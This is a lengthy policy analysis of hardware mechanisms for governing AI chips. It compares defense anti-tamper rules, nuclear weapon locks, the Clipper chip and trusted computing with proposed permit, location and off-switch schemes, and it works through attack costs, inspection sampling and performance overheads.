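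The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages arms sales, circulated detailed anti-tamper guidelines with its *Statement of Anti-Tamper (AT) Measures in the Letter of Offer and Acceptance* (2000). The guidelines call for protection that makes reverse engineering so slow and expensive that a newer version will have replaced the technology by the time anyone succeeds. Each program that uses anti-tamper must state how long the protection should hold, and a third party tests it on actual or representative parts. Foreign customers may have to leave some repairs to the contractor or a US government facility. Under DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, the US government reserves the right to build such protection into weapons it sells.

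An AI regulator could also set a target in years, since a chip loses much of its value once better ones are on sale. The repair rule would help with seals, which technicians break whenever they fix a server, although shipping every faulty server to an approved workshop would be expensive. But the Pentagon mainly protects secrets, and an enemy who takes apart one captured missile may learn how they all work. A regulator mainly protects a function, such as a chip's permit check, and an owner who physically disables that check gains the use of only that chip, unless the work reveals a shortcut for the rest.

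Little is public about anti-tamper methods. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives two examples, encrypted software and coatings that make it hard to remove a component without damaging it. A program can usually disclose that it uses anti-tamper, but it may classify how. Four of five programs with experience choosing anti-tamper protection had trouble deciding how much was enough, and GAO did not evaluate whether any program's protection was sufficient. Anti-tamper therefore gives AI regulators a precedent for the goal, but no public evidence that a device can resist tampering by a state.

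Nuclear weapons have the best-known locks. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found nuclear weapons ready for use on allied aircraft, with an allied pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry on the tarmac. The United States then developed the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon. According to published accounts from the 1980s, entering too many wrong codes would make some weapons unusable until a weapons plant rebuilt them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists this lock along with two other warhead features. Command disablement lets someone deliberately disable critical parts, and active protection disables them when it senses tampering. The three features resemble a license, an off switch and a tamper-responding enclosure, respectively.

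However, the weapon has guards as well as a lock. In NATO, an American unit keeps custody of the weapon until it receives a valid release order, so a thief would have to get past the guards before attacking the lock. A regulator lacks this protection because it has no guards of its own in a company's data center.

Nuclear locks are even more secret than anti-tamper technology. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) restricts information about how the controls work and about weaknesses that could allow unauthorized use or block authorized use. Only people with a specific authorization and a need to know may see it. The secrecy makes sense because a thief could use this information, but it also prevents AI chip designers from studying the designs or learning from their failures. The US government can accept secret locks on its own weapons because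 it controls the people who design and check them, but the foreign owner of an AI chip has no such control.

Nuclear weapons also need protection from their suppliers. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) sets rules against unauthorized use and "denial of authorized use," in which the weapon fails to work for those entitled to use it. The order also calls for protection against parts with malicious content that could override or weaken the controls. A sabotaged lock might let a thief use the weapon or prevent the president from using it. Engineers must also check whether a measure against one danger makes another worse.

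That order is the clearest exception to the inversion on the defense side, because a single device has to withstand both its holder and its maker. It also requires controls to start working as early as possible during assembly and stay in place as long as possible during dismantlement, a rule that could also apply to AI chips. If an AI chip needed a permit from its first test onward, it would be locked if someone stole it from a warehouse.

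### The supplier's place in AI governance

A regulator depends on the designer and the foundry to build the mechanism honestly. The designer might leave a way around the permit check for favored customers, or its government might order it to exempt domestic companies. The regulator would then have to look for sabotage much as a defense ministry does.

The owner worries instead that the mechanism does more than its maker admits, a concern Chinese officials have raised about Nvidia's chips. For example, a location check might also send out data. Owners raised similar objections in two earlier disputes, over telephones in the 1990s and personal computers in the early 2000s.

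### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen when it had legal authority. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the White House adopted the plan in February 1994 and named the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury to hold the keys.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the key escrow worked. Each chip had its own unit key, and the government held a copy, split between two agencies so that neither could listen alone. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the unit key. Investigators who intercepted the call could obtain the unit key, decrypt the block and then decrypt the conversation.

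The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret, which is one reason the chip had to resist tampering by its owners. To win support, NIST asked outside experts to review the cipher, and in July 1993 they reported in its favor. The public could not check their findings until the government declassified the cipher in 1998.

The chip didn't reliably constrain a dishonest owner either. In 1994 Blaze found that the receiving chip used only a 16-bit checksum to decide whether the block was valid. About one random block in 65,536 would pass, so a caller could keep trying blocks until one did, without opening a chip. The call would then have the NSA's strong encryption, but investigators would find nothing useful in the block.

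CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) treats Clipper as a warning and Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example. The Secure Enclave is a security module that makes sure only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on a phone or laptop. CNAS argues that well-designed governance mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. This is convincing as a matter of design, because a permit or location check can work without a copy of the keys that protect the owner's data, whereas Clipper could not serve its purpose without giving the government access to calls.

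The owner's worry remains, though. The government announced Clipper's back door, so buyers could refuse the product, but the owner of an AI chip would have to rule out a back door that nobody had announced. The Apple comparison is also a little generous, because Apple's customers trust one company to design the module and set its rules. A data center in a rival country would have less reason to trust an American chipmaker and an American regulator.

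### Trusted computing and the owner override

About ten years after Clipper, Microsoft and a consortium called the Trusted Computing Group planned new security hardware for personal computers. In *Trusted Computing*, Seth Schoen (2003) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported much of the plan, agreeing that computers needed a safe place for keys and better separation between programs. He objected to remote attestation because it could protect a computer against its owner as well as against intruders, and wrote that "treating computer owners as adversaries is not progress in computer security."

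Schoen was thinking mainly of companies that wanted to control their customers. A bank might require an attestation on its website and turn away anyone using a rival's browser. In 2003 customers could get around such a rule by making their browser identify itself as a different one, but they couldn't falsify a signed attestation. When supporters replied that attestation was voluntary, Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to agree if refusing cut them off from services they needed.

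Schoen's remedy, described in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, was an "owner override." The security chip keeps a record of the software on the computer and normally signs that record for attestation. With the override, an owner who was physically present could tell the chip to sign a different record of their choice. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still expose changes made without the owner's knowledge, but the owner could hide deliberate changes.

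Schoen accepted that the override would rule out some uses, such as stopping cheating in online games or relying on calculations done on a computer whose owner might be dishonest. AI compute governance would need to rely on such calculations. If an AI chip had an owner override, its owner could sign a false report of how much computation a training run had used. Checking the chip's location by signal timing might still work, since the override wouldn't reveal the chip's private key.

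The override had a legal alternative, a rule against misusing attestation. A 2003 reply published by Stanford CIS, a law school center, compared the two without choosing between them, and suggested that lawyers might prefer the rule and technologists the override. An AI regulator can't offer the override without giving up reliable reports, so the legal remedy is the more useful precedent. A law could limit what data the regulator may request from a chip and who may see it, and let owners appeal when the regulator refuses a permit. But these protections would mean much less to an owner in another country, who might not trust the regulator's courts.

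The companies had resisted the override when Schoen wrote. By 2024, according to CNAS, many video games were using security chips of this kind to prevent cheating, a use that Schoen said an override would rule out. Millions of people evidently accept a computer that can be used to provide evidence against them, at least to play games.

Schoen also worried that a maker might secretly add functions to the hardware. Security chips are a good place to hide them because they handle secrets and send out data that looks random. For example, many digital signatures include a random number. The maker could program the chip to choose that number so that it contained a few bits of a secret key, and the owner would see only a valid signature. Engineers can close this channel by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, but the owner would still have to check that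 the chip had no other hidden channel.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

Nuclear arms control has the closest precedent for distrust in both directions. Suppose a host country says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. An inspector can check this by measuring the radiation, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how the host designs its weapons. The host must know that the equipment leaks no secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspector must know that its readings are true, which they call authentication.

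The usual solution is an information barrier. The device takes the full measurement inside a closed box, compares it with limits both sides have agreed on, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later jointly developed one. In AI governance, the owner would be the host, with model weights and training methods to protect, and the regulator would be the inspector.

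Hosts and inspectors use several methods to build trust in the box:

- **Joint design.** Both sides agree on every part and leave out anything the measurement doesn't need, such as a radio or permanent memory.
- **Simple parts.** Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a detector around a processor from 1975. It has only a few thousand transistors, which makes it much easier to inspect than a modern chip, and nobody making it in the 1970s had a reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection.
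- **Test objects.** The inspector checks that the light turns green for a known plutonium source and red for something else.
- **Random selection.** One side builds several identical copies. The other picks one to use and takes some of the rest apart.
- **Seals and joint custody.** Neither side gets to be alone with the equipment between its inspection and its use.

Random selection works well even with few copies. Suppose the host builds ten, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and opens three of the others. The host cheats successfully if the copy in use is altered and the three opened copies are clean. Its best plan is to alter two, which gives it about a 13% chance. If it alters more, the inspector is more likely to open one of them. This assumes that opening an altered copy always reveals the change, which would be optimistic for a modern chip.

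The host will also usually not let the inspector take home the copy that measured the warhead, because it may still contain secret data. The inspector opens only copies that never measured the warhead, and has to rely on seals and joint custody for the one that did. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to verify the dismantling of warheads, so the evidence for these methods comes from exercises and demonstrations.

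The guarantee processor in flexHEG applies the same idea to AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* presents it as a substitute for a neutral inspector, because rival states would struggle to find one they all trusted. The paper also calls for supply chain monitoring that satisfies every party. Ansari names two published designs for security processors that the designers of flexHEG recommend, OpenTitan and Caliptra. The owner and the regulator could each pick finished processors at random from a batch and send them to laboratories of their choice. They would need to do this before installation and before either had been alone with the parts.

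The comparison with arms control weakens once the chips are running. A warhead detector works briefly while both sides watch, then can go back under seal. A guarantee processor would have to work for years in the owner's building, where the owner might gain a lot by defeating it. It would also have to keep up with an AI chip's data traffic, so its designers couldn't build it from 1970s parts.

### Who needs to be sure of whom

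This table lists what each party in AI compute governance needs to know about the others. Each row is for the party that needs the assurance.

| | About the designer | About the foundry | About the owner | About the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer needs to know** | – | It builds the layout unchanged, makes no extra chips and keeps the design secret | It won't copy the design or resell chips to banned buyers | It will protect trade secrets and won't demand hidden access |
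| **Foundry needs to know** | The layout is the approved one, so nobody can blame the foundry for a planted flaw | – | It isn't a front for a banned buyer | Its inspectors will keep manufacturing methods secret |
| **Owner needs to know** | The mechanism does only what the published design describes | The chip matches that design, and nobody has copied its keys | – | It asks only the agreed questions, renews permits fairly and guards its signing key |
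| **Regulator needs to know** | The mechanism works and has no way around it | The foundry built it as designed and declared every chip | It hasn't opened, moved or impersonated the chip | – |

Defense chip assurance deals mostly with the owner's doubts about the designer and the foundry. AI compute governance adds a regulator who doubts the owner. Calling these threat models inverted correctly describes the main adversary in each field, but not the whole threat model in either. The owner of an AI chip still has all the doubts that a defense ministry has, and also has to worry about the regulator.

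A government that regulates companies at home and trusts the domestic firm that designs their chips can reasonably spend most of its effort on dishonest owners. In a treaty between rivals, however, each state would own chips and regulate the other's. A state whose companies also designed the chips would be a supplier too, and its rival would have reason to suspect it in all three roles.

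## How do production numbers change the problem?

Two governments can examine ten warhead detectors by hand. Military programs also often buy custom chips in small numbers, but AI companies buy chips by the million. That larger number changes what an attack costs and how an inspector should look for one.

### How many chips there are

In 2005 the Defense Science Board put the Pentagon's purchases at 1 or 2% of the chip market. According to the National Academies, advanced factories make money by producing a few designs in huge numbers, but the Pentagon needs at least some custom designs in small numbers. When several designs share a wafer, each exposure prints one copy of every design on an area of less than 900 square millimeters. A standard wafer has room for about 60 exposures, so each program sharing the wafer gets about 60 chips. Production orders can be much larger, but a military that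 buys a few thousand missiles needs only a few thousand of each custom chip.

By contrast, TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) reports an order from a single customer, with deliveries through 2028. Even with only one large die per chip, that order would fill about 50,000 wafers.

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for the first nine months of 2025 add up to about 7.7 million chips, a pace of some 10 million a year. If sales in 2026 matched that pace, the total would now be close to 30 million. The real figure is probably higher, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own AI chip rose by about 65% in one quarter of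 2026, to roughly 800,000.

These figures are estimates because most companies don't publish their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges whose upper end is typically about twice the lower end. It counts chips when they are ready for installation and doesn't subtract those that owners have since retired.

AI chips are still a tiny share of all chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of less than one in 400,000. Even if that share had since grown tenfold, it would be only one in 40,000, so the set of regulated chips would still be small. AI chips are also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

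### What volume does to an attacker

A saboteur may need only one bad batch, if it ends up in the right weapon. If the sabotage is in the mask, the factory copies it into every chip made with that mask, with no further work by the saboteur.

An evader needs thousands of working chips. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier AI developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to stop anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Those smugglers only had to move the chips, but if the chips had needed a permit to keep working, they would also have had to break into each one.

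The average cost of an attack per chip is

F/N + m

where F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips the attacker uses it on, and m is the cost of the work on each chip. The table assumes that F is $10 million. It compares a software attack that costs $10 per chip with a physical attack that costs $20,000 per chip. Both values of m are illustrative.

| Chips attacked (N) | F/N | Cost per chip, software attack | Cost per chip, physical attack |
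|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $100,010 | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,010 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,010 | $21,000 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $110 | $20,100 |

For 100,000 chips, the software attack costs $11 million and the physical attack about $2 billion. The physical attack would therefore add about $20,000 to the cost of each chip, which is most of the price of another one. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's own figures imply an average price of about $25,000 for the H100 and its successor, the H200.

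Making an attack hard to develop therefore protects a weapon much better than it protects an AI cluster. The NSA's level 2 covers attacks that take up to 50 person-years of expert work, which would be $15 million at $300,000 per person-year. That is a lot to spend disabling one radar, but an evader with 100,000 chips would pay only $150 for each. Once someone publishes the method, everyone else can skip most of the development cost. A regulator who worries about large clusters should care mainly about m.

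Giving each chip its own private key helps keep m high, because an evader has to extract a key from every chip it wants to impersonate. If all chips shared a key, one extraction would be enough to impersonate any of them. Separate keys only help in this way if the regulator notices when several machines use the same key. To limit the damage from a stolen permit-signing key, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a permit.

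The need for physical work on each chip also keeps m high. The same paper notes that the features on current AI chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. It also recommends placing security transistors right beside essential circuits, so that a mistake while editing them ruins the chip.

A small chance of failure on each edit becomes a large one when a chip needs thousands of edits. Suppose an evader must disable 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 security blocks, with a 99.9% chance of success on each. If any failure ruins the chip, the chance of unlocking it is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. The evader would use up about 150 chips, worth some $3.7 million, for each one it unlocked. This assumes that the evader has to edit the blocks one at a time and can't exploit a flaw they all share.

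Time is another part of m. If unlocking one chip occupies a machine for a day, an evader with 20 machines needs 500 days to unlock 10,000 chips, and the chips lose value during that time. But a rich evader can spend more on F to reduce m, for example by building an automated line that opens and edits chips. If a skilled technician took a week to defeat one chip in a test, multiplying that effort by 10,000 would then overstate the cost of defeating 10,000 chips.

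### What volume does to an inspector

Large numbers make sampling efficient. If a share p of the chips in a data center has been altered and an inspector examines n chips at random, the chance that all n are unaltered is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share altered | Altered chips in a cluster of 100,000 | Inspections needed |
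|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The inspector has a complete list of the chips and chooses from it at random.
- The owner can't swap or repair a chip between the choice and the inspection.
- An inspection always recognizes an altered chip. If it misses half of them, the inspector needs about twice as many inspections, or 598 instead of 299.
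- The sample is a small part of the total. Otherwise the inspector needs somewhat fewer.

The number of inspections needed to detect tampering depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on cluster size. An inspector must inspect about 299 chips to detect tampering when 1% have been altered, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. An evader that wants 10,000 unlocked chips out of 100,000 has to alter a tenth of them, and 29 inspections would probably expose it.

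Small production runs make chip assurance much harder for a ministry. If someone has swapped one chip in a batch of 60, the ministry has to examine 57 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If the examination destroys the chips, only three will be left to use. Sabotage in the mask is easier to find because it affects every chip, so the ministry needs to examine only one.

Inspections also have to be quick. Imaging one layer of an H100 would take an estimated three and a half years, as discussed earlier, so imaging one layer of each of 299 chips would take more than 1,000 microscope-years. A regulator looking for changes made by the owner needs a faster method, such as checking a seal or taking an X-ray. At an hour each, 2,995 checks would take ten inspectors seven or eight weeks.

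An inspector who picks chips from the racks can't find one that has left the building. A better method would be to draw serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records and ask the owners to show those chips. If 2% of a manufacturer's chips had gone to smugglers, 149 such requests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That would show that smuggling was happening, which regulators already know, but it wouldn't locate the other smuggled chips. Locating them requires checking every chip, and only an automatic check such as signal timing could do this regularly for millions of chips.

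### How false alarms add up

If tamper sensors give one false alarm a year for every 1,000 chips, a ministry with 60 chips would see one about every 17 years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year, or two a week, and 30 million chips worldwide would have more than 80 a day.

The ministry could send an engineer to investigate its one alarm. An AI regulator would need an automatic first step, such as requesting a new attestation or checking the data center's camera recordings, and could then send inspectors to the suspicious cases. It also couldn't treat each alarm as an offense, because it would then accuse every large owner of cheating about twice a week.

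An owner could try to hide real tampering among the false alarms, but this gets harder the more chips it opens. If it opened 100 chips a year, the cluster's alarm rate would double, which the regulator might blame on a bad batch of sensors. At that pace, the owner would need a century to unlock 10,000 chips. If it opened them all within a month, the alarms would be impossible to miss, unless the owner could silence the sensors first.

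### Which defense practices scale

Design review scales best because its cost doesn't depend on the number of chips. A $10 million review adds $100,000 to the price of each of 100 military chips, but only $1 to each of 10 million AI chips. The table sorts the other main practices by how they would have to change.

| Defense practice | For millions of AI chips |
|---|---|
| Imaging a few chips to check the masks | Scales, because one set of masks prints very many chips |
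| Examining every lot | Needs automated tests for all lots and imaging for a random sample |
| Testing every chip electrically | Scales, because manufacturers already do it by machine |
| Tracking every part by hand | Affordable up to delivery, but needs automation afterward |
| Inspecting parts in service | Needs random sampling |
| Investigating every alarm in person | Needs an automatic first step |

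A manufacturing lot is usually 25 wafers, or about 1,500 large dies. Ten million dies a year would come in more than 6,000 lots, far too many for a laboratory to take apart a chip from each. If saboteurs had tampered with 1% of the lots, examining one chip from each of 299 randomly chosen lots would probably expose them, as long as the chip from a bad lot showed the change. This is enough to discourage a factory that would lose its customers if caught, but it's less reassuring for a ministry that can't accept even one bad lot in a critical weapon.

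Tracking AI chips by hand is more practical than it sounds because the chips are so expensive. If each chip changes hands five times before delivery and each handover takes ten minutes of paperwork, tracking 10 million chips a year would be full-time work for about 4,000 people. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $42 per chip, or 0.2% of a $25,000 price. But after delivery, the owner's staff would fill in the records, so the regulator would need signed replies from the chips instead.

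### Chips already sold

New rules would come too late for the 20 million or more AI chips already delivered, which lack the protected meters and tamper-proof enclosures described earlier. But a firmware update could add a location or permit check to many of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, because both generations have fused keys and secure boot. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch that relies on existing security hardware, but warns that a skilled physical attacker might need to defeat only one part.

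An owner who plans to cheat would also refuse the update. A regulator could pressure the owner by making new chips, repairs or software support conditional on installing it. This might work with a cloud company that buys new hardware every year, but not with a smuggler.

Old chips lose importance quickly. Epoch AI reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, the chips in use today would provide about 38% of total capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. Epoch AI also found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs.

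But even a small share of the old stock is a lot of computing power. One percent of 20 million chips is 200,000, twice the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for a typical frontier developer. A secret project might accept older, slower chips if that meant it had no mechanism to defeat. So for several years after protected chips go on sale, a regulator would still have to look for large clusters by other means, such as their electricity use.

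Defense ministries have old chips too, and may keep them for decades because weapons stay in service that long. But a ministry can order its own forces to replace a suspect part, while a regulator may not know who has the old AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, and no American regulator can recall those chips or require new firmware for them.

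## How much lost speed, heat and cost will each side accept?

An AI company will compare any chip with a governance mechanism to the unprotected chips it already has, and it will notice small losses of speed. The record only partly supports the common assumption that defense ministries, by contrast, will accept any overhead for security.

### What defense has accepted

Under Trusted Foundry, the Pentagon accepted manufacturing processes well behind commercial ones and paid for cleared staff and secure packaging rooms. Rules on suppliers and exports delayed the military GPS chip by more than two years. But according to Coleman, the Air Force panel knew of no military program that had made reducing risk a priority regardless of cost when making chips.

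The panel instead recommended a principle from British workplace safety, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable." A program keeps adding protection until the next measure would require money, time or trouble far out of proportion to the risk it removes. That stopping point will differ between a nuclear weapon and an office computer.

This principle only works if somebody knows the costs. Estimates for adding a classified production process to a commercial factory ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, or $2,000 to $50,000 per chip if spread over 100,000 military chips. The panel said the estimates weren't credible without analysis to justify them. It also wanted to know what quantifiable assurance would cost and how it would affect program budgets. The Pentagon often hasn't known the price of chip security, so nobody can say how much it is willing to pay.

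Weapons also have physical limits that money can't remove. The GPS program accepted a delay, but it couldn't use an older chip because its receiver card had strict limits on size, weight and power.

However, a weapon's processor usually has a fixed job. If a radar must process each echo within a millisecond, a security feature can raise the processing time from 0.8 to 0.9 milliseconds without harm. An AI developer has no such margin, because it can use any extra speed to train a larger model or serve more customers.

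### What a 2% slowdown costs

If a mechanism slows every chip in a cluster of 100,000 by 2%, the owner loses the work of 2,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is $60 million, before counting the power and buildings that the slower chips still need.

Suppose a separate security block adds $5 to the cost of making each chip and doesn't slow it down. The whole cluster costs $500,000 more, less than a hundredth of the cost of the slowdown. A designer should nearly always spend more on silicon to avoid losing speed.

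Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. These figures give a scale for judging the five main burdens a mechanism imposes: slower computation, chip area, heat removal, harder repair and downtime, though they are not survey results.

### Slower computation

The best measurements come from confidential computing, which attested reports about training would probably rely on. Yin and Wang (2026), of the confidential-computing company Phala, found that Nvidia's B300 chip multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with the protection on. But throughput fell by 13 to 27% when the chips ran language models for users. The delays arise because the hardware has to encrypt data and commands that move between the main processor and the AI chip, or between AI chips.

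*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares runs on a single server with eight B200 chips, changing only whether the protection was on. With it on, sending one task to a chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Language-model software may send about 180 small tasks for each step of its output. In a simplified test, the protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the software sent the tasks separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them.

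The loss of throughput depends heavily on the software. Unpatched software on one chip lost 34 to 39% of its throughput, and patches cut the loss to about 1% in most tests. Longer answers also reduced the loss. On eight chips, throughput fell by 14% with answers of roughly 200 words, but by only 1 to 4% with answers of roughly 1,500 words.

Other measurements vary just as much. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two language models on the older H100 and advised operators to reserve 15 to 25% spare capacity. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower speed. As percentages of normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, advertises 98% of normal performance, but its 14 throughput results show an average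 loss of nearly 4%. Tinfoil (2026), which sells private AI services, also measured training.

| Source | Nvidia chip | Throughput lost when answering prompts | Throughput lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% when well configured, 34–39% unpatched | 10–12%, or 19% with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1–7.5% | – |
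| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% | – |
| Tinfoil | Blackwell generation | – | 18–32% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% | – |

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, but several of the figures are unflattering to it. Software probably explains the gap between the two B300 results, since Nvidia used versions patched for this purpose.

Training matters most to a regulator who wants to limit dangerous models, and its losses are the hardest to remove. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and encryption cuts the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18%. A 10% loss across 100,000 chips would cost $300 million at the same assumed price. That is well above what Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept, even under regulation.

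These figures cover no more than eight chips in one server. With the protection on, an AI chip can't exchange data directly with the network card that links it to other servers. The data has to go through the main processor, which is slower. The table includes no measurements of that slowdown. A new standard for connecting devices securely could allow direct exchange, but the B200 system didn't yet support it.

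The slowdown from protection has been shrinking, though. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that protected training steps on four chips took 8.7 times as long on average as unprotected ones. For one version of the language model GPT-2, they took almost 42 times as long, and still three times as long after tuning. The improvement since then is clearly large, but it can't be stated precisely because the studies used different models and methods. Nvidia says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Rubin generation performs comparably with and without protection, but gives no figures there.

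Estimates of lost speed made before the hardware existed can be too low. Petrie and Aarne calculated how much computing power an H100 would need to encrypt all traffic on its links to other chips. The links carry 900 billion bytes per second, and encryption needs about 75 operations per byte. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so encryption would use about 3% of its computing power. The measured losses in training speed on newer chips are at least three times that, probably because the calculation includes the arithmetic but not the time chips spend waiting for data.

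### Chip area

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes scattering 10,000 security blocks across a chip and estimates that they would take up 0.5% of an H100. That figure is still an estimate, based on a published circuit that checks signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors per gate.

If a finished wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 large dies, each die costs about $330, and the 0.5% taken up by the blocks costs less than $2. But the H100's die is already close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the blocks would take space from circuits that do useful work. If speed fell in proportion, the loss would be worth $150 on a $30,000 chip.

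That is within the 1 to 2% that developers might tolerate, and would still be if the blocks needed twice the space. Under the proposal, the blocks would also go where signals arrive earlier than they need to, so they shouldn't slow the circuits around them.

### Heat and repair

Confidential computing doesn't add to the heat problem. The B200 chips drew no more power with it on, and sometimes drew less because they spent more time waiting. But a sealed enclosure is much harder to cool. O'Gara and colleagues note that much existing work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.

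Petrie and Aarne put the power of one B200 at up to 1,200 watts. At that power, a barrier that adds 0.01 °C per watt of thermal resistance makes the chip 12 °C hotter. The same barrier would make a 5-watt security device 0.05 °C hotter.

They describe several ways to get the heat out:

- A very thin, heat-conducting enclosure wall could sit between the chip and its cooling plate.
- Air could pass through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensors would check that nobody had disturbed the foam.
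- Cooling pipes could pass through the wall, with a similar protective layer inside them.
- A closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Each option adds parts or makes cooling less effective, and Petrie and Aarne give no measurements for any option on an AI chip. Bulky cooling also slows communication between chips, because chips that sit farther apart need longer cables.

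Repair may be an even bigger obstacle. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever opened an enclosure after sealing it. If 5% of chips fail each year, the chance of at least one failure in an enclosure's first year is 5% with one chip, 34% with eight, and about 97% with the 72 chips of a large Nvidia rack.

The manufacturer could seal in spare chips. At that failure rate, about 14% of chips would fail within three years, so the owner would need to buy roughly one spare for every six working chips. Owners replace dead chips anyway, so not all of this is an extra cost. But they would pay for the spares upfront, and they would lose chips that a technician could have fixed by replacing a cable. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work well in Nvidia's rack, where chips communicate through central switches, but less well in the grids that connect Google's chips, where one dead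 chip disrupts the routes between others.

Smaller enclosures reduce the repair problem but can require more encryption. If the enclosure covers only the processor, an owner could tap the connection between the processor and its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting that traffic as well would take about 11% of an H100's computing power. An enclosure that also contains the memory avoids this loss but has more parts that can fail.

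### Downtime

A permit system can shut down a data center by accident, because chips stop if the connection to the issuer fails and their permits run out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests permits that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices in case the main connection fails. The three-month interval in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would make accidental shutdowns less likely, but it would also let an owner who had lost the regulator's approval keep operating for longer.

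An occasional outage costs less than a small permanent slowdown. A cluster worth $3 billion that lasts three years costs about $2.7 million a day. A 2% slowdown over those three years loses as much computing as 22 days of complete shutdown. If the permit system caused one full day of downtime over the same three years, the owner would lose less than 0.1% of the cluster's computing time.

This comparison assumes that the whole cluster stops and restarts cleanly. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one chip with a missing permit or a false tamper alarm can hold up all the others. A mechanism that stopped a single chip once a day could therefore waste far more computing time than that chip alone would lose. Operators could limit these losses by saving the run's progress often and keeping spare chips ready.

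### Which mechanisms fit the market

The last column of this table is a judgment based on the tolerances that Petrie and Aarne suggest.

| Mechanism | Main cost to the owner | Basis for the cost | Would a performance-driven buyer accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | An occasional signed message | Inference from how it works | Yes |
| One security block that checks permits | A few dollars per chip, and some risk of downtime | Assumed price | Yes on cost, if permits last long enough |
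| Thousands of embedded off-switches | About 0.5% of chip area | Proposer's estimate | Probably, if the estimate holds |
| Attested reports about answering prompts | 1–7.5% of throughput with good software | Measured | Often |
| Attested reports about training | 10–32% of throughput | Measured on small systems | Only with strong government backing |
| Sealed enclosure | Cooling, spare chips and lost repairs | Proposers' designs and assumed failure rates | Not yet |

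Mechanisms fit this market best when they act only occasionally and worst when they handle all of a chip's data. A regulator could make training reports cheaper by checking less. Petrie and Aarne suggest that if hardware can't encrypt all traffic, it could verify a random sample at a small fraction of the cost. Random checks could miss a small falsehood, but an owner who misreported a large part of a training run would have to falsify a lot of traffic and would probably be caught.

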